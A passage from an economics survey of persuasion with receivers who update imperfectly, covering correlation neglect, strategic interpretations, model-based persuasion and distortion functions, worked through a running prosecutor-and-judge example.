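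The proof for n states builds on the same idea. Each of the m reports names one state, the true one with probability a = 1/n + 1/√m and each of the others with probability b = 1/n − 1/((n − 1)√m). If a share z(ω) of the reports name state ω, the receiver's belief in ω is proportional to p(ω)(a/b)^(m·z(ω)).

The sender first finds the shares that would produce the belief he wants. These shares differ from an even split of 1/n each by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m. He has to round to whole numbers of reports, but one report more or less changes the receiver's odds only by the factor a/b, which tends to 1.

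In each state, the sender then sends a set of reports with the shares he wants as often as he can. The rest of the time he sends sets in which every report names the same state, chosen so that each report by itself still has the probabilities a and b. As m grows, the shares he wants and the probabilities he has to respect all approach 1/n, so he needs these correcting sets less and less often. The probability that the receiver ends up close to the intended belief therefore tends to 1.

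If payoffs don't jump at problematic points, the sender's expected payoff approaches what he would get by choosing the receiver's belief freely in each state. A sender like the prosecutor, who wants the same belief in every state, can approach that payoff using only copies of one signal.

### What the theorem needs

Levy and colleagues call their 2022 analysis a worst-case scenario. The sender can commit and can send as many signals as he likes, and the receiver does not suspect that the signals are correlated.

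Commitment keeps each report as accurate as the receiver thinks. If the enemy could choose the reports after learning where the attack would come from, he would always have two of the three informants name the wrong side. Each informant would then be right only a third of the time, and a general who knew this would treat each report as evidence for the opposite side. In practice a source's reputation may replace commitment, since a newspaper that wants readers to keep trusting it cannot be wrong too often. Hidden repetition does not hurt a receiver who allows for it, as the judge does in Arieli and Stewart's model.

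Some aims require many more signals than others. The prosecutor gets 99 percent of defendants convicted with 59 copies. By the method above, the enemy would need roughly 14,000 informants to fool the general 99 percent of the time. Levy and colleagues also prove that with any fixed number of signals, a sender can rarely make the receiver almost certain of something false. If the judge convicted only when at least 99 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get 0.4 percent of innocent defendants convicted with one report and 34 percent with five copies.

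The receiver's limited attention also weakens the sender. Levy and colleagues give the example of a political strategist who posts under many aliases without knowing which posts a voter will read. If the posts are copies, only the number she reads matters. A judge who read only four of the prosecutor's five copies would put the probability of guilt at 0.46 and acquit. Limited attention hurts the sender more when the signals are negatively correlated. If the general heard from only two of her three informants, chosen at random, the enemy would fool her one time in six, which is less often than he could with a single informant.

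The December 2018 paper also considers a receiver who allows for some correlation. She accepts that a combination of results may be between 1/c and c times as likely as it would be if the reports were independent. She then acts on the lowest probability that this allows, which for the judge means dividing the odds of guilt by c². With c = 2, the prosecutor gets only 53 convictions per 100 from two copies, so he would do better to file one report. But he gets 75 from five copies and 86 from ten, and the number still tends to 100, because she applies the same discount however many reports arrive. A receiver whose discount grew with the number of reports could prevent this. The 2022 article leaves partial neglect to later work.

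### Media owners and election campaigns

Levy and colleagues mention Facebook campaigns for a no-deal Brexit that looked like separate grassroots movements but, according to the *Guardian*, shared an administrator. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (2021), Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin model strategists who coordinate many such outlets. Each outlet's reputation fixes how often it must be right, and voters know this, so a strategist controls only which outlets are right at the same time.

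Suppose ten outlets are each right 80 percent of the time, and two policies, left and right, are equally likely to be the better one. The right-wing strategist already has his supporters' votes, but he wants them as convinced as possible so that they campaign harder. When the right-wing policy is better, he has eight outlets favour it, and his supporters become almost certain that it is better. When it is worse, only two outlets on average may favour it. He has six favour it a third of the time, which raises his supporters' belief that it is better to 0.94, and none the rest of the time. On average, their belief that the right-wing policy is better is 0.66, up from 0.5. The left-wing strategist does the reverse, and the same belief among his supporters falls to an average of 0.34. If voters understood the correlation, both averages would stay at 0.5.

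Swing voters listen to everyone, and a strategist who controls all ten outlets gets the median voter's support two thirds of the time. That voter therefore chooses the worse policy in one election out of six. Levy and colleagues note that the strategist could win over rational voters equally often by arranging the outlets differently, so correlation neglect is not the cause.

Correlation neglect harms voters when two strategists compete with five outlets each. Rational voters would learn which policy is better. Voters who neglect correlation count outlets, so each strategist randomises how many of his outlets favour him to stop the other from countering. The median voter then errs 6.7 percent of the time. She errs less often than under a single strategist, but a majority of ten independent outlets would mislead her only 0.6 percent of the time. As the number of outlets grows, her error rate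 rises towards 8 percent.

Levy and colleagues had reached similar conclusions about media owners. Owners' power grows with the number of outlets they own. Readers always gain when a regulator breaks up a conglomerate, even if the new owners all share the old one's bias, presumably because they can no longer coordinate who reports what. But owners with different interests may make the news less informative, as competing strategists do. It also follows that a regulator cannot measure media bias by checking each outlet separately, because each may be as accurate as its readers believe.

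### Averaging instead of multiplying

Many people make the opposite mistake when they combine evidence. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2024) ask how likely a newborn is to have a genetic trait after testing positive on two independent tests. The trait occurs in 1 percent of newborns. Of the babies who test positive on the first test, 70 percent have it, and of those who test positive on the second, 20 percent do. The correct answer is 98.3 percent. The second result is strong evidence because, on its own, it raises the probability from 1 percent to 20 percent. A common answer in their surveys is 45 percent, the average of 70 and 20.

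A receiver with correlation neglect would get this question right, because the tests really are independent. A judge who averages correctly ends up at 0.72 after two copies of the positive forensic result, but she also ends up at 0.72 after two independent positive results, when she should be at 0.94.

The prosecutor gains nothing from copying when he faces a receiver who averages posteriors. Each report's posterior averages to 0.3 over all cases, so the average of several posteriors does too, however he correlates them. Because that average is never negative, it can be 0.5 or more in at most 60 percent of cases. The enemy cannot fully manipulate the general either. Azrieli and Das use the fact that when a state is false, a correct updater's belief in it averages no more than her prior. So if the attack will come from the west, the general's average of her informants' posteriors for the east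 is at most 0.5 in expectation, and it can reach two thirds in at most three quarters of cases. They apply the same reasoning to conservative updating, where it also limits the sender.

Averaging, however, wastes independent evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein study a jury that can convict only unanimously, in which each juror combines her own evidence with what she can infer from the others' votes. If the jury is large and its members update correctly, it nearly always reaches the right verdict. If they average, it acquits almost everyone. Uninformative reports can also sway a judge who averages. Suppose a positive test has raised her belief to 0.72, and the defence files two further reports that contain no information. A judge who updates correctly would ignore them, as would one with correlation neglect. The averaging judge counts each as 0.3, so her belief drops to 0.44 and she acquits.

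## Senders who supply the interpretation, from 2019

The judge who treated copied reports as independent made that mistake on her own. Since 2019, economists have also studied senders who lead a receiver into a mistake by explaining evidence she cannot fully interpret alone. These senders can change her conclusions without changing the evidence.

### Explaining part of the message

Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019), in *Strategic Interpretations*, compare the receiver to a tourist who does not know the local language. The sender's message has K parts, each with two possible values. He, or someone on his side, gives the receiver accurate statistics on how some of the parts relate to the state. Eliaz and colleagues call this selection a "dictionary". The receiver applies Bayes' rule to the parts the dictionary covers and ignores the rest. Like the players in Jehiel's analogy-based theory, she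 has correct but incomplete statistics, but here the sender decides which ones she gets.

Suppose the prosecutor's file has two entries, each a code of 1 or 0 that the judge cannot read without help. If the defendant is guilty, both entries are 1, and the prosecutor explains one of them, chosen by a coin toss. If the defendant is innocent, the file reads (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and he explains only the entry that is 1. The judge therefore always learns, correctly, that the entry in question is 1 for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. If her prior is p, her belief in guilt becomes

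p ÷ (p + (1 − p)/2),

which is at least 0.5 whenever p is at least 1/3. From that prior upwards, the prosecutor wins every case. If the judge understood the whole file, he could win at most a share 2p of cases, or two thirds at a prior of 1/3.

Our judge's prior is 0.3, slightly too low for this plan, which would raise her belief only to 0.46. The prosecutor therefore gives a (0, 0) file to 1/7 of innocent defendants and each of the two mixed files to 3/7 of them. An explained 1 now raises her belief to exactly 0.5, and he wins 90 convictions per 100 defendants, including 60 of innocent people.

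With more entries, the prosecutor can do even better. Files on guilty defendants contain only 1s. In a file on an innocent defendant, he must not explain any 0, because the judge would learn that guilty defendants never have a 0 in that entry. He should explain all the 1s, because a larger set of 1s is rarer among innocent defendants and so looks more incriminating. He also wants each explained combination to occur in as few innocent defendants' files as possible, so no explained set should contain another. If he explained entries 1 and 2 in one file and only entry 1 in another, the first file would also fit the second pattern and make it more common.

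The question is then how many sets of entries he can find, none of which contains another. Sperner's theorem, a result in combinatorics, gives the answer: he should take all the sets that contain half of the entries (rounded down if K is odd). Their number is S = K! ÷ (⌊K/2⌋! × ⌈K/2⌉!), where the brackets mean rounding down and up. If each pattern occurs in a share 1/S of innocent files, the judge's belief is p ÷ (p + (1 − p)/S), and she always convicts when

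p ≥ 1/(1 + S).

Below that cutoff the prosecutor wins a share p(1 + S) of cases.

| Entries in the file (K) | Patterns (S) | Prior at which he always wins | The same, if he can explain only one entry per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 20 | 1/21 | 1/7 |
| 10 | 252 | 1/253 | 1/11 |

With three entries, the prosecutor convicts everyone our judge sees. Eliaz and colleagues accept that a sender is unlikely to have statistics for every half of a long message, and the last column shows how much weaker he is without them. When he always wins, he also needs no commitment, because every file he might send leads to a conviction and he has no reason to depart from the plan once he knows the truth.

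### What the judge could infer from silence

A judge who sees (1, 0) and hears an explanation of only the first entry might ask why the prosecutor skipped the second. Eliaz and colleagues reply that his choice of entry carries no information, because he explains the first entry half the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The judge would learn nothing even from full records of which entries he explains and when. The clue is the 0 in the entry he skipped, and she has no data on what it means. This reply covers a judge who relies strictly on data, but not one who guesses that a prosecutor explains whatever suits him and that an unexplained code that differs from the explained one is probably good news for the defendant.

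Eliaz and colleagues also let a share λ of receivers understand everything, like people who get their news from an objective outlet that explains every part of a politician's message. Once λ reaches 1 − 1/S, the sender does best to ignore the other receivers and persuade as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does. With two entries in the file, this happens when half of all judges understand it. If only a quarter do, the prosecutor wins 75 cases in 100. With four entries, he keeps exploiting the uninformed judges until five sixths understand the file, and he still wins 76 cases in 100 when half do. The published version, *Strategic interpretations* (2021), also examines how well the result withstands the objection about selective explanation.

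The sender can also explain the parts separately, without saying how they are related. The receiver then treats them as independent, as Levy and colleagues' receiver does with her signals, but here the sender can choose which parts to explain for each message.

*Persuasion with endogenous misspecified beliefs* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2021) studies a sender who can blur a message by pooling it with others, as an official does by blacking out parts of a document. The receiver knows how the original messages arise but not how the sender chooses what to black out. Suppose the original report says "fingerprints match" for every guilty defendant. For an innocent one it gives one of three grounds for release, each equally often: a confirmed alibi, a mistaken witness or another person's confession. The prosecutor redacts every report so that it could be read as either "fingerprints match" or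 one of the three grounds. A judge who reads "match or alibi" reasons that this covers every guilty defendant and a third of the innocent ones. With a prior probability of guilt of 0.3, she raises her estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/3) = 0.56. But if the prosecutor picks the alternative at random for guilty defendants, the redacted report gives no information about guilt, and the correct probability is still 0.3.

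### Explanations that fit the facts

These senders prepare the message and its explanation together, whereas a lawyer giving a closing speech explains evidence that everyone has already seen. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019; published 2021) studies a persuader who cannot change or hide the data. He proposes a model, which gives the probability of the observed data in each state. The receiver has her own model and switches to his if it fits at least as well. A model's *fit* is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over the states using her prior.

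This rule limits what he can make her believe. Let F be the fit of her own model and μ₀(ω) her prior for state ω. Under his model, her posterior for ω is μ₀(ω) times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the fit. The probability is at most 1, and the fit must be at least F, or she would reject the model. Therefore

posterior for ω ≤ μ₀(ω) ÷ F.

The sender can lead the receiver to any belief μ for which μ(ω) is at most μ₀(ω) ÷ F in every state ω, where μ₀ is the prior and F is the probability of the data under the receiver's own model. He does this by proposing a model in which the data have probability μ(ω)F ÷ μ₀(ω) in state ω. These probabilities never exceed 1, and the proposed model fits the data exactly as well as the receiver's.

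If the judge correctly understands the earlier forensic test, which is positive for 60 percent of guilty defendants and 10 percent of innocent ones, she gives a negative result a probability of 0.75. By reinterpreting that result, the prosecutor can raise her belief in guilt to at most 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4. This is above the correct figure of 0.16 but below the 0.5 she needs to convict, so she still acquits. To win, he needs evidence whose probability under her own model is at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

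More evidence helps the prosecutor. If the laboratory runs three independent tests, even the most likely outcome, three negatives, has a probability of only 0.53. He can tell the judge that every guilty defendant tests negative three times, perhaps because guilty people know how to beat the test, and that only a third of innocent ones do. That model fits the results as well as the true one and raises her estimate of the probability of guilt to 0.57, when the correct figure is 0.04. Every other outcome is less likely, so he can raise her estimate even further. She therefore convicts everyone and is right in 30 cases out of 100, compared with about 87 if she interpreted the results on her own.

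Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove the general result that a receiver with enough data open to interpretation can be led to any belief that the unambiguous data do not rule out, while enough unambiguous data protect her. Models that fit the data better also move her beliefs less, because she learns little from data she would expect under the model. A persuader therefore does best when the data are surprising under the receiver's own model.

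The three-test example requires a judge who will entertain any model, even one in which a negative test points to guilt. Less extreme models can also mislead. In an example by Schwartzstein and Sunderam, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially thinks every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If she assumes that one rate applies to all the companies, she puts the sixth company's chance of success at 57 percent. The entrepreneur says that "this time is different" because the rate changed after the second company, so only the last three count. Under his model, her forecast rises to 80 percent. The record has a probability of 8.3 percent under his model and 1.7 percent under hers, so she switches to his, even if hers is true.

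Jim Collins's management book *Good to Great* made a similar argument about 11 companies whose shares did very well for 15 years. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a model in which the companies' average returns changed at the start of that period fits the book's 30 years of data eight times better than one with constant returns. But Collins had selected the companies because of their returns. When later years are added, in which the companies did slightly worse than the market, the model with a change fits 25 percent worse.

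A statistician would call this overfitting, and the receiver never corrects for it. She cannot think of models herself, and she ignores the persuader's motives and the fact that he chose his model after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold if she demands a better fit from biased persuaders, or averages the models she has heard instead of choosing one. But the size of the effect can change considerably. After three negative tests, a judge who averaged her own model and the prosecutor's in proportion to their fit would put the probability of guilt at 0.38 at most, and would acquit.

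### Rival explanations

Suppose a defence lawyer can also propose a model. He can say that the test results were bound to turn out as they did, whether or not the defendant was guilty. This model gives the data a probability of 1, so no other model can fit better, and under it the judge stays at her prior of 0.3. She acquits everyone and is right 70 times in 100, compared with 30 with the prosecutor alone and 87 if she ignored both lawyers.

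Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when two persuaders want to move a fully open-minded receiver in opposite directions, she ends up at her prior. They contrast this with competition in Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework, where rival lawyers who choose what evidence to produce reveal the truth. A judge who instead hears competing explanations learns nothing from evidence that is open to interpretation.

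An honest expert also does better by overfitting. Suppose the expert wants the judge to hold the correct belief of 0.04 after three negative tests. If he describes the test accurately, the prosecutor's story fits equally well and can win. The expert can instead say that every innocent defendant tests negative three times and that 9 percent of guilty ones do. The true figures are 73 and 6 percent. This account also leads to the correct belief, but it gives the result a probability of 0.73, which is a better fit than the truth provides. The prosecutor can then raise the judge's belief to 0.41 at most. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that people who feel obliged to mention chance, such as climate scientists explaining short-term changes in temperature, argue at a disadvantage.

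A mixed audience limits the persuader. In their example, a broker wants two investors to buy a fund that has had high returns, and each will buy if the fund is more likely than not to be good. Oscar initially puts the chance that the fund is good at 40 percent and the chance of high returns at 64 percent. Pat puts them at 20 and 35 percent. The broker could persuade either investor in private, but cannot persuade both with the same model. Oscar accepts only models in which at least 40 percent of bad funds have high returns, and under any such model Pat thinks the fund has at most about a 38 percent chance of being good.

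A persuader's model can still be better than the receiver's own. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the receiver's gain into an information component, the value of having the true model instead of her own, and a framing component, the value of having the persuader's model instead of the true one. A patient who cannot interpret a scan may gain from a doctor's slanted reading of it. If her own model was already true, the information component is zero and she cannot gain.

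### Several stories told in advance

Explaining a result only after seeing it may arouse suspicion. For example, a politician who calls an election rigged after losing is less believable than one who warned of it beforehand. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a sender who must speak before the result is known but may offer several models. The receiver starts with no model of her own and later adopts whichever one fits the result best.

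Suppose a judge does not know how to read the forensic test. Before the result comes in, the prosecutor tells her two stories. In one, all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones test positive. In the other, all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones test negative. A positive result has probability 0.6 under the first story and 0.4 under the second, so she adopts the first after a positive and the second after a negative. Either way, her belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and the prosecutor wins. The belief of a receiver who sticks to one model cannot rise after every possible result.

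Aina's main theorem shows which beliefs a sender can produce in this way. For each result, take the best fit of any story that leads to the intended belief. By the argument above, this is 1 divided by the largest ratio of the intended belief to the prior in any state. The sender can produce the whole list of beliefs exactly when these best fits add up to at least 1. He can then give each story the best fit for its own result and spread the rest of its probability over the other results without fitting any of them better than that result's own story does. If the best fits add up to less than 1, each story has too much probability left over, and for at least one result, a story meant for another result fits better than the intended one.

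The best fit that leaves the judge at 0.5 is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the fits for two such results add up to 1.2. The prosecutor could raise her belief to at most 0.6 whichever result occurs. If the test had four possible results, he could lead her to any belief after each one. In general, this is possible when the prior of every state is at least 1 divided by the number of results.

A judge who has her own model is better protected. Aina shows that the sender then faces the limit that Schwartzstein and Sunderam found for each test result, and that he does no worse by having to speak before the result is known. So a judge who understands the forensic test will acquit after a negative result, however many stories she has heard.

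The same stories can move people's beliefs further apart. In Aina's election example, voters hear an official story, that counting errors are very rare, and a conspiracy theory, that a victory for Bob would almost never be reported. A voter who starts out 70 percent sure that Bob will be the rightful winner ends up more than 80 percent sure whichever result is announced, adopting the conspiracy theory if he loses. A voter who starts at 30 percent ends up almost certain either way that he is not the rightful winner, because she adopts the conspiracy theory only if he wins.

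Aina finds a similar pattern in surveys on the 2020 US election, in which Donald Trump alleged fraud well before the vote. Before the election, Democrats were 10.9 percentage points more likely than Republicans to trust that officials would count their own vote accurately. Afterwards the gap was 51.7 points. Some widening is normal because supporters of a losing candidate usually lose some trust in the count, but the gap widened much more in 2020 than in earlier elections. Aina calls the evidence suggestive.

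### The price of consistency

*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) shows that the judge can be worse off if the prosecutor has to commit to one coherent model before the result is known. The receiver knows how common each state and each result is, but not how states and results are connected. She accepts any model that gets the frequency of each result right. A model is coherent if the probabilities of the possible results add up to 1 in every state.

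Suppose that a cruder test is right for 75 percent of defendants, whether guilty or innocent. Of 100 defendants, 40 test positive and 60 negative. The prosecutor can wait for the result and, whichever it is, tell the judge that every guilty defendant gets it. Her belief in guilt is then 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 after a positive and 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5 after a negative, so she always convicts. His explanations for the two results contradict each other, but she hears only one of them.

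If the prosecutor must give his interpretation before the test result is known, he cannot make both results incriminating. Negative results are more common, so he does best to say that guilty defendants always test negative, and that a positive result therefore proves innocence. The judge then reads the test backwards, convicting the 60 who test negative, of whom 7.5 on average are guilty, and acquitting the 40 who test positive, of whom 22.5 are guilty.

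Ispano also considers a sender who knows the state when he proposes his story. If the defendant is guilty, a positive result is more likely, so the prosecutor tells the judge to trust the test. If the defendant is innocent, he tells the same backwards story as before. A sender who designs the test would choose Kamenica and Gentzkow's investigation and explain it truthfully.

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
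|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the judge reads the test correctly | 40 | 75 |
| Explain the test before the result | 60 | 25 |
| Explain it before the result, knowing whether the defendant is guilty | 75 | 40 |
| Explain it after the result | 100 | 30 |
| Design the test | 60 | 70 |

Among the arrangements in which the prosecutor has a say, the judge does worst when the prosecutor has the least freedom and must speak first. This happens only if she is willing to believe that a positive test proves innocence and unfavourable results are more common than favourable ones. If favourable results are more common, the prosecutor has no reason to reverse their meaning, and making him speak first never hurts her.

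### Choosing the evidence and its meaning

In Ichihashi and Meng's *The Design and Interpretation of Information* (2021), the sender publicly chooses a signal, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, and may propose another reading of the result once it is known. The receiver understands the true signal but adopts the sender's reading if it fits the result better. Ichihashi and Meng rule out readings that reverse a result, so a negative test can never count as evidence of guilt. Without this rule, the sender could run an uninformative test with many possible results and lead the receiver to any belief he liked after each one.

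With two states and this rule, the sender can use an interpretation only to pull the receiver back towards her prior. After a result that should take her to belief μ, he can choose any belief between μ and the prior. We can find his best payoff by plotting, for each μ, the highest payoff he could get in that range, and taking the concave closure of that graph. Our prosecutor still gets 60 per 100, because pulling a judge back from 0 to 0.3 wins no conviction. Most of his gains in the three-test example came from reversing the meaning of three negative results, and the rest from overstating a single positive one. This rule allows neither.

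The sender gains from supplying the interpretation when an intermediate belief is worth something to him. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to work or not, and a doctor prescribes it in proportion to her belief that it works. Her payoff is 1 minus the square of her error. The manufacturer's payoff rises linearly from 0 when the doctor is sure that the treatment fails to 0.49 at some low belief L, then to 0.5 at a belief of one half, and then to 1 when she is sure that it works. If he can only design the trial, his best trial leaves her either at L or certain that the treatment works. If he can also interpret the result, he runs a trial that reveals the truth and dismisses a bad result as noise, so that her belief stays at one half after a bad result.

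| | L = 0.4 | L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's payoff if he only designs the trial | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Her payoff from the fully revealing trial, read correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Her payoff from that trial with his interpretation | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Ichihashi and Meng call the change from the first row to the second the information effect, and the change from the second to the third the interpretation effect. With two states, the information effect is never negative, because a sender who can explain away bad news risks less by running a revealing trial. The interpretation effect is never positive. In this example, the doctor gains overall if L is above 0.25 and loses if it is below. With three or more states, the sender may choose a less revealing trial than he would without interpretation, because making two states harder to tell apart can make his later explanation more convincing.

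### Hope as a reason to believe

The predictions in this line of work depend on why people accept an explanation. Ispano's receiver checks an explanation against how often each result occurs, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam's favours one that makes the data unsurprising. In Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), whose model Aina summarises, the public chooses between competing narratives, each paired with a policy. A narrative is a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. People favour the pair that promises the best outcome, as long as the narrative correctly predicts how often each outcome occurs. The equilibrium is a long-run distribution over these pairs.

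Eliaz and Spiegler later found, with a co-author, that a wrong causal model with enough variables can make two barely related things look almost perfectly correlated while correctly predicting how often each occurs. Aina also describes this work. The sender in *Causal Persuasion* (2026) supplies a wrong causal model too. Experimenters have begun to test which explanations people accept, mostly using Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule that people accept the one that fits the data better.

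## A general method for mistakes in updating, from 2020

Alonso and Câmara solved the prosecutor's problem for a judge with a different prior by showing that the correct posterior determines hers. Levy and colleagues could not use this approach for a judge who neglects correlation. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020; final version 2022) identifies the mistakes for which this approach works and solves the sender's problem for all of them with one method. The sender updates correctly, knows how the receiver errs and commits to a signal.

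### Mistakes that depend only on the correct posterior

Write μ for the correct posterior after a message and D(μ) for the belief the receiver actually forms. An updating rule has a *distortion function* D if her belief depends on μ and the prior, and on nothing else about the signal. Conservative updating is the simplest example. A judge with χ = 0.2 covers only 80 percent of the distance from her prior to the correct posterior, so

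D(μ) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8μ.

After the positive forensic result, her belief should rise to 0.72, but it rises only to 0.636. The same would happen after an eyewitness report that warranted a belief of 0.72.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that an updating rule has a distortion function exactly when the receiver forms the same belief after any two messages, one of which is a fixed number of times as likely as the other in every state. The messages may come from the same signal or from different ones. Suppose that a rarer kind of evidence turns up for 30 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of the innocent, half as often as a positive forensic result in each group. The ratio is 6 to 1 for both kinds of evidence, so Bayes' rule gives a 0.72 probability of guilt after either. A judge whose rule meets the condition may arrive at a different probability, but it will be the same after both. Her belief does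 not depend on the message's label or on which other messages might have arrived.

This is because, for a given prior, likelihood ratios and correct posteriors correspond one to one, so a belief that depends only on the ratios is a function of the correct posterior. The correspondence also gives a way to measure D. To find D(0.72), an experimenter can show the judge a message that occurs for every guilty defendant and for one innocent defendant in six, and ask her how likely guilt is.

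A judge with correlation neglect fails the test. The correct posterior is 0.72 after either one positive forensic report or two copies of it, but she moves to 0.72 after one and 0.94 after two. De Clippel and Zhang's example has two equally likely states, A and B, and a message in two parts. The whole message is equally likely in both states, so the correct posterior for A is 0.5. Each part alone is more likely in A, by a ratio that depends on a number γ between ¼ and ½. At γ = ¼, the ratio is 2 to 1, and a receiver who treats the parts as independent gives A a probability of 0.80. At γ = ½, the ratio is 3 to 2, and she gives A a probability of 0.69. The correct posterior is 0.5 in both cases, so her belief is not a function of it. A receiver who averages the parts also fails, with beliefs of 0.67 and 0.60.

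Some other receivers discussed earlier also fail. A careful laboratory's positive result warrants a belief of 0.72, but the judge who ignores laboratories' names forms a belief of 0.56. The same judge would form a belief of 0.72 after equally strong evidence from another source. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver responds to a message's probability as well as to the ratios, because a persuader can reinterpret a rare message more freely than a common one.

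A distortion function can also fail to exist because the receiver's mistakes are random. Sun (2024), in *Misinterpreted Persuasion*, studies a receiver who sometimes mistakes one message for another, so the same evidence can leave her with either of two beliefs. Suppose our judge misreads g as i, or i as g, one time in ten. If she knows this, the prosecutor has to make g more convincing. He wins 54 cases per 100 instead of 60, and she is still right 70 times. If she does not know, he can keep his original investigation. He then wins 58 cases, and she is right only 66 times. Sun finds the same pattern in a binary persuasion model. Errors that the receiver allows for hurt only the sender, but he does better if she is unaware of them, because she then demands too little information.

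### The distorted concave closure

Correct posteriors depend only on the prior and the signal, so the sender can produce any distribution of them that averages to the prior, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. The receiver's errors affect only which action she takes at each correct posterior.

For every μ, compute D(μ) and find the action a(D(μ)) that is best for the receiver at that belief. Then let

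w(μ) = Σ μ(ω) × (the sender's payoff from a(D(μ)) in state ω), summing over the states ω.

The receiver chooses an action using the distorted belief, and w is the sender's expected payoff from that action under the correct posterior. The usual argument then applies with w in place of v. The sender's best payoff is the concave closure of w at the prior, and he never needs more messages than there are states.

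If D rises with μ, the prosecutor's w jumps from 0 to 1 at the correct posterior t where D(t) = 0.5. If t is above 0.3, his best investigation produces correct posteriors of 0 and t, and he wins a share 0.3 ÷ t of all cases. For the conservative judge with χ = 0.2, solving 0.06 + 0.8t = 0.5 gives t = 0.55. The prosecutor then wins 54.5 percent of cases and flags 35 percent of innocent defendants, compared with 43 percent when the judge is Bayesian.

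In the standard model, a Bayesian receiver keeps her prior after an empty signal, but a distorted receiver may change her belief, because D(μ₀) need not equal μ₀. The judge who ignores the prior and goes by the evidence alone is an extreme example. Before she receives any report, her probability of guilt is 0.3 and she acquits. If the prosecutor files a report that contains no information, she updates from even odds, reaches 0.5 and convicts, so he can win every case by filing such reports.

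The blank-page prediction assumes that an empty report triggers an update and the absence of a report does not. De Clippel and Zhang therefore compare the concave closure with the sender's payoff from sending nothing, which may be higher. Kamenica and Gentzkow's simpler test for whether the sender gains, based on whether there is information he would share, still works for rules that have a continuous distortion function and leave the prior unchanged after an empty signal.

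### Conservative, Grether and divisible updating

The conservative judge's beliefs still average to her prior, but Azrieli and Das point out that her belief in each state never falls below χ times its prior. With χ = 0.2, even conclusive evidence from one signal leaves her belief in guilt between 0.06 and 0.86. If χ is above 5/7, her belief in guilt cannot reach 0.5, and the prosecutor wins no cases.

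De Clippel and Zhang treat this rule as a special case of a pull towards a fixed belief ν*, where the judge holds the belief D(μ) = χν* + (1 − χ)μ when the correct posterior is μ. In conservative updating, ν* is the prior. If the judge is instead pulled towards certainty of guilt, and χ is again 0.2, she convicts once the correct posterior reaches 0.375, and the prosecutor wins 80 percent of cases.

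Grether's rule raises both ingredients of Bayes' rule to a power. With two states, it gives

belief odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β.

A receiver with α below 1 gives the prior too little weight, an error called *base-rate neglect*. One with β below 1 infers too little from new evidence, and one with β above 1 infers too much. The likelihood ratio equals the correct posterior odds divided by the prior odds, so the distortion function in terms of odds is

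belief odds = (prior odds)^(α − β) × (correct posterior odds)^β.

The judge convicts at even odds, so the message g must have a likelihood ratio of at least (7/3)^(α/β). The prosecutor can flag every guilty defendant and a share (3/7)^(α/β) of the innocent ones, which gives him 30 + 70 × (3/7)^(α/β) convictions per 100. Only the ratio of α to β matters, so a judge who halves the weight of the prior convicts as many people as one who doubles the weight of the evidence. A judge who counts two copies of one report also convicts this many, because double counting amounts to setting β = 2. A judge who underweights the prior and the evidence equally convicts as often as a Bayesian judge.

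| Judge | Correct posterior at which she convicts | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.2 | 0.55 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Infers too little (α = 1, β = ½) | 0.70 | 42.9 | 87.1 |
| Neglects the base rate (α = ½, β = 1) | 0.40 | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| Infers too much (α = 1, β = 2) | 0.40 | 75.8 | 54.2 |

*Divisible* rules are those that give the same final belief whether the receiver processes several pieces of evidence together or one after another. The term comes from Cripps, in *Divisible Updating*, and the general form is

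belief = F⁻¹(Bayes' rule applied to F(prior) and the message),

where F is a continuous one-to-one function from beliefs to beliefs with a continuous inverse. The receiver translates her prior into another scale, updates correctly there and translates the result back. As *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* notes, Grether's rule is divisible only if α = 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, F takes the square root of each probability and rescales. Conservative updating is not divisible. Two independent positive forensic results take the judge with χ = 0.2 to 0.81 if she considers them together, and to 0.86 if she considers one and then the other.

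The method also covers a receiver who updates correctly and then decides badly. In experiments, people often act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. If W is the function that makes this adjustment, then D = W. Suppose W replaces the odds by their square root. Even odds don't change, so the prosecutor still wins 60 percent of cases against a judge who convicts at 0.5. But a judge who convicts only at 0.9 would need a correct posterior of 0.988, and the prosecutor would win 30.4 percent of cases instead of 33.3. The judge would still have a distortion function if she also applied W to the prior before updating.

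### Beliefs in coarse steps

Some people think in a few levels of confidence, such as "unlikely", "could go either way" and "probably". *Coarse Bayesian Updating* (Jakobsen, 2025) gives a general model of this. The receiver divides all possible beliefs into cells, each with one representative belief. After a message, she finds the cell that contains the correct posterior and adopts its representative. She doesn't need to calculate the posterior exactly, only to know which cell it is in. Each cell must be convex, meaning that it contains every belief between any two of its members. With two states, each cell is an interval.

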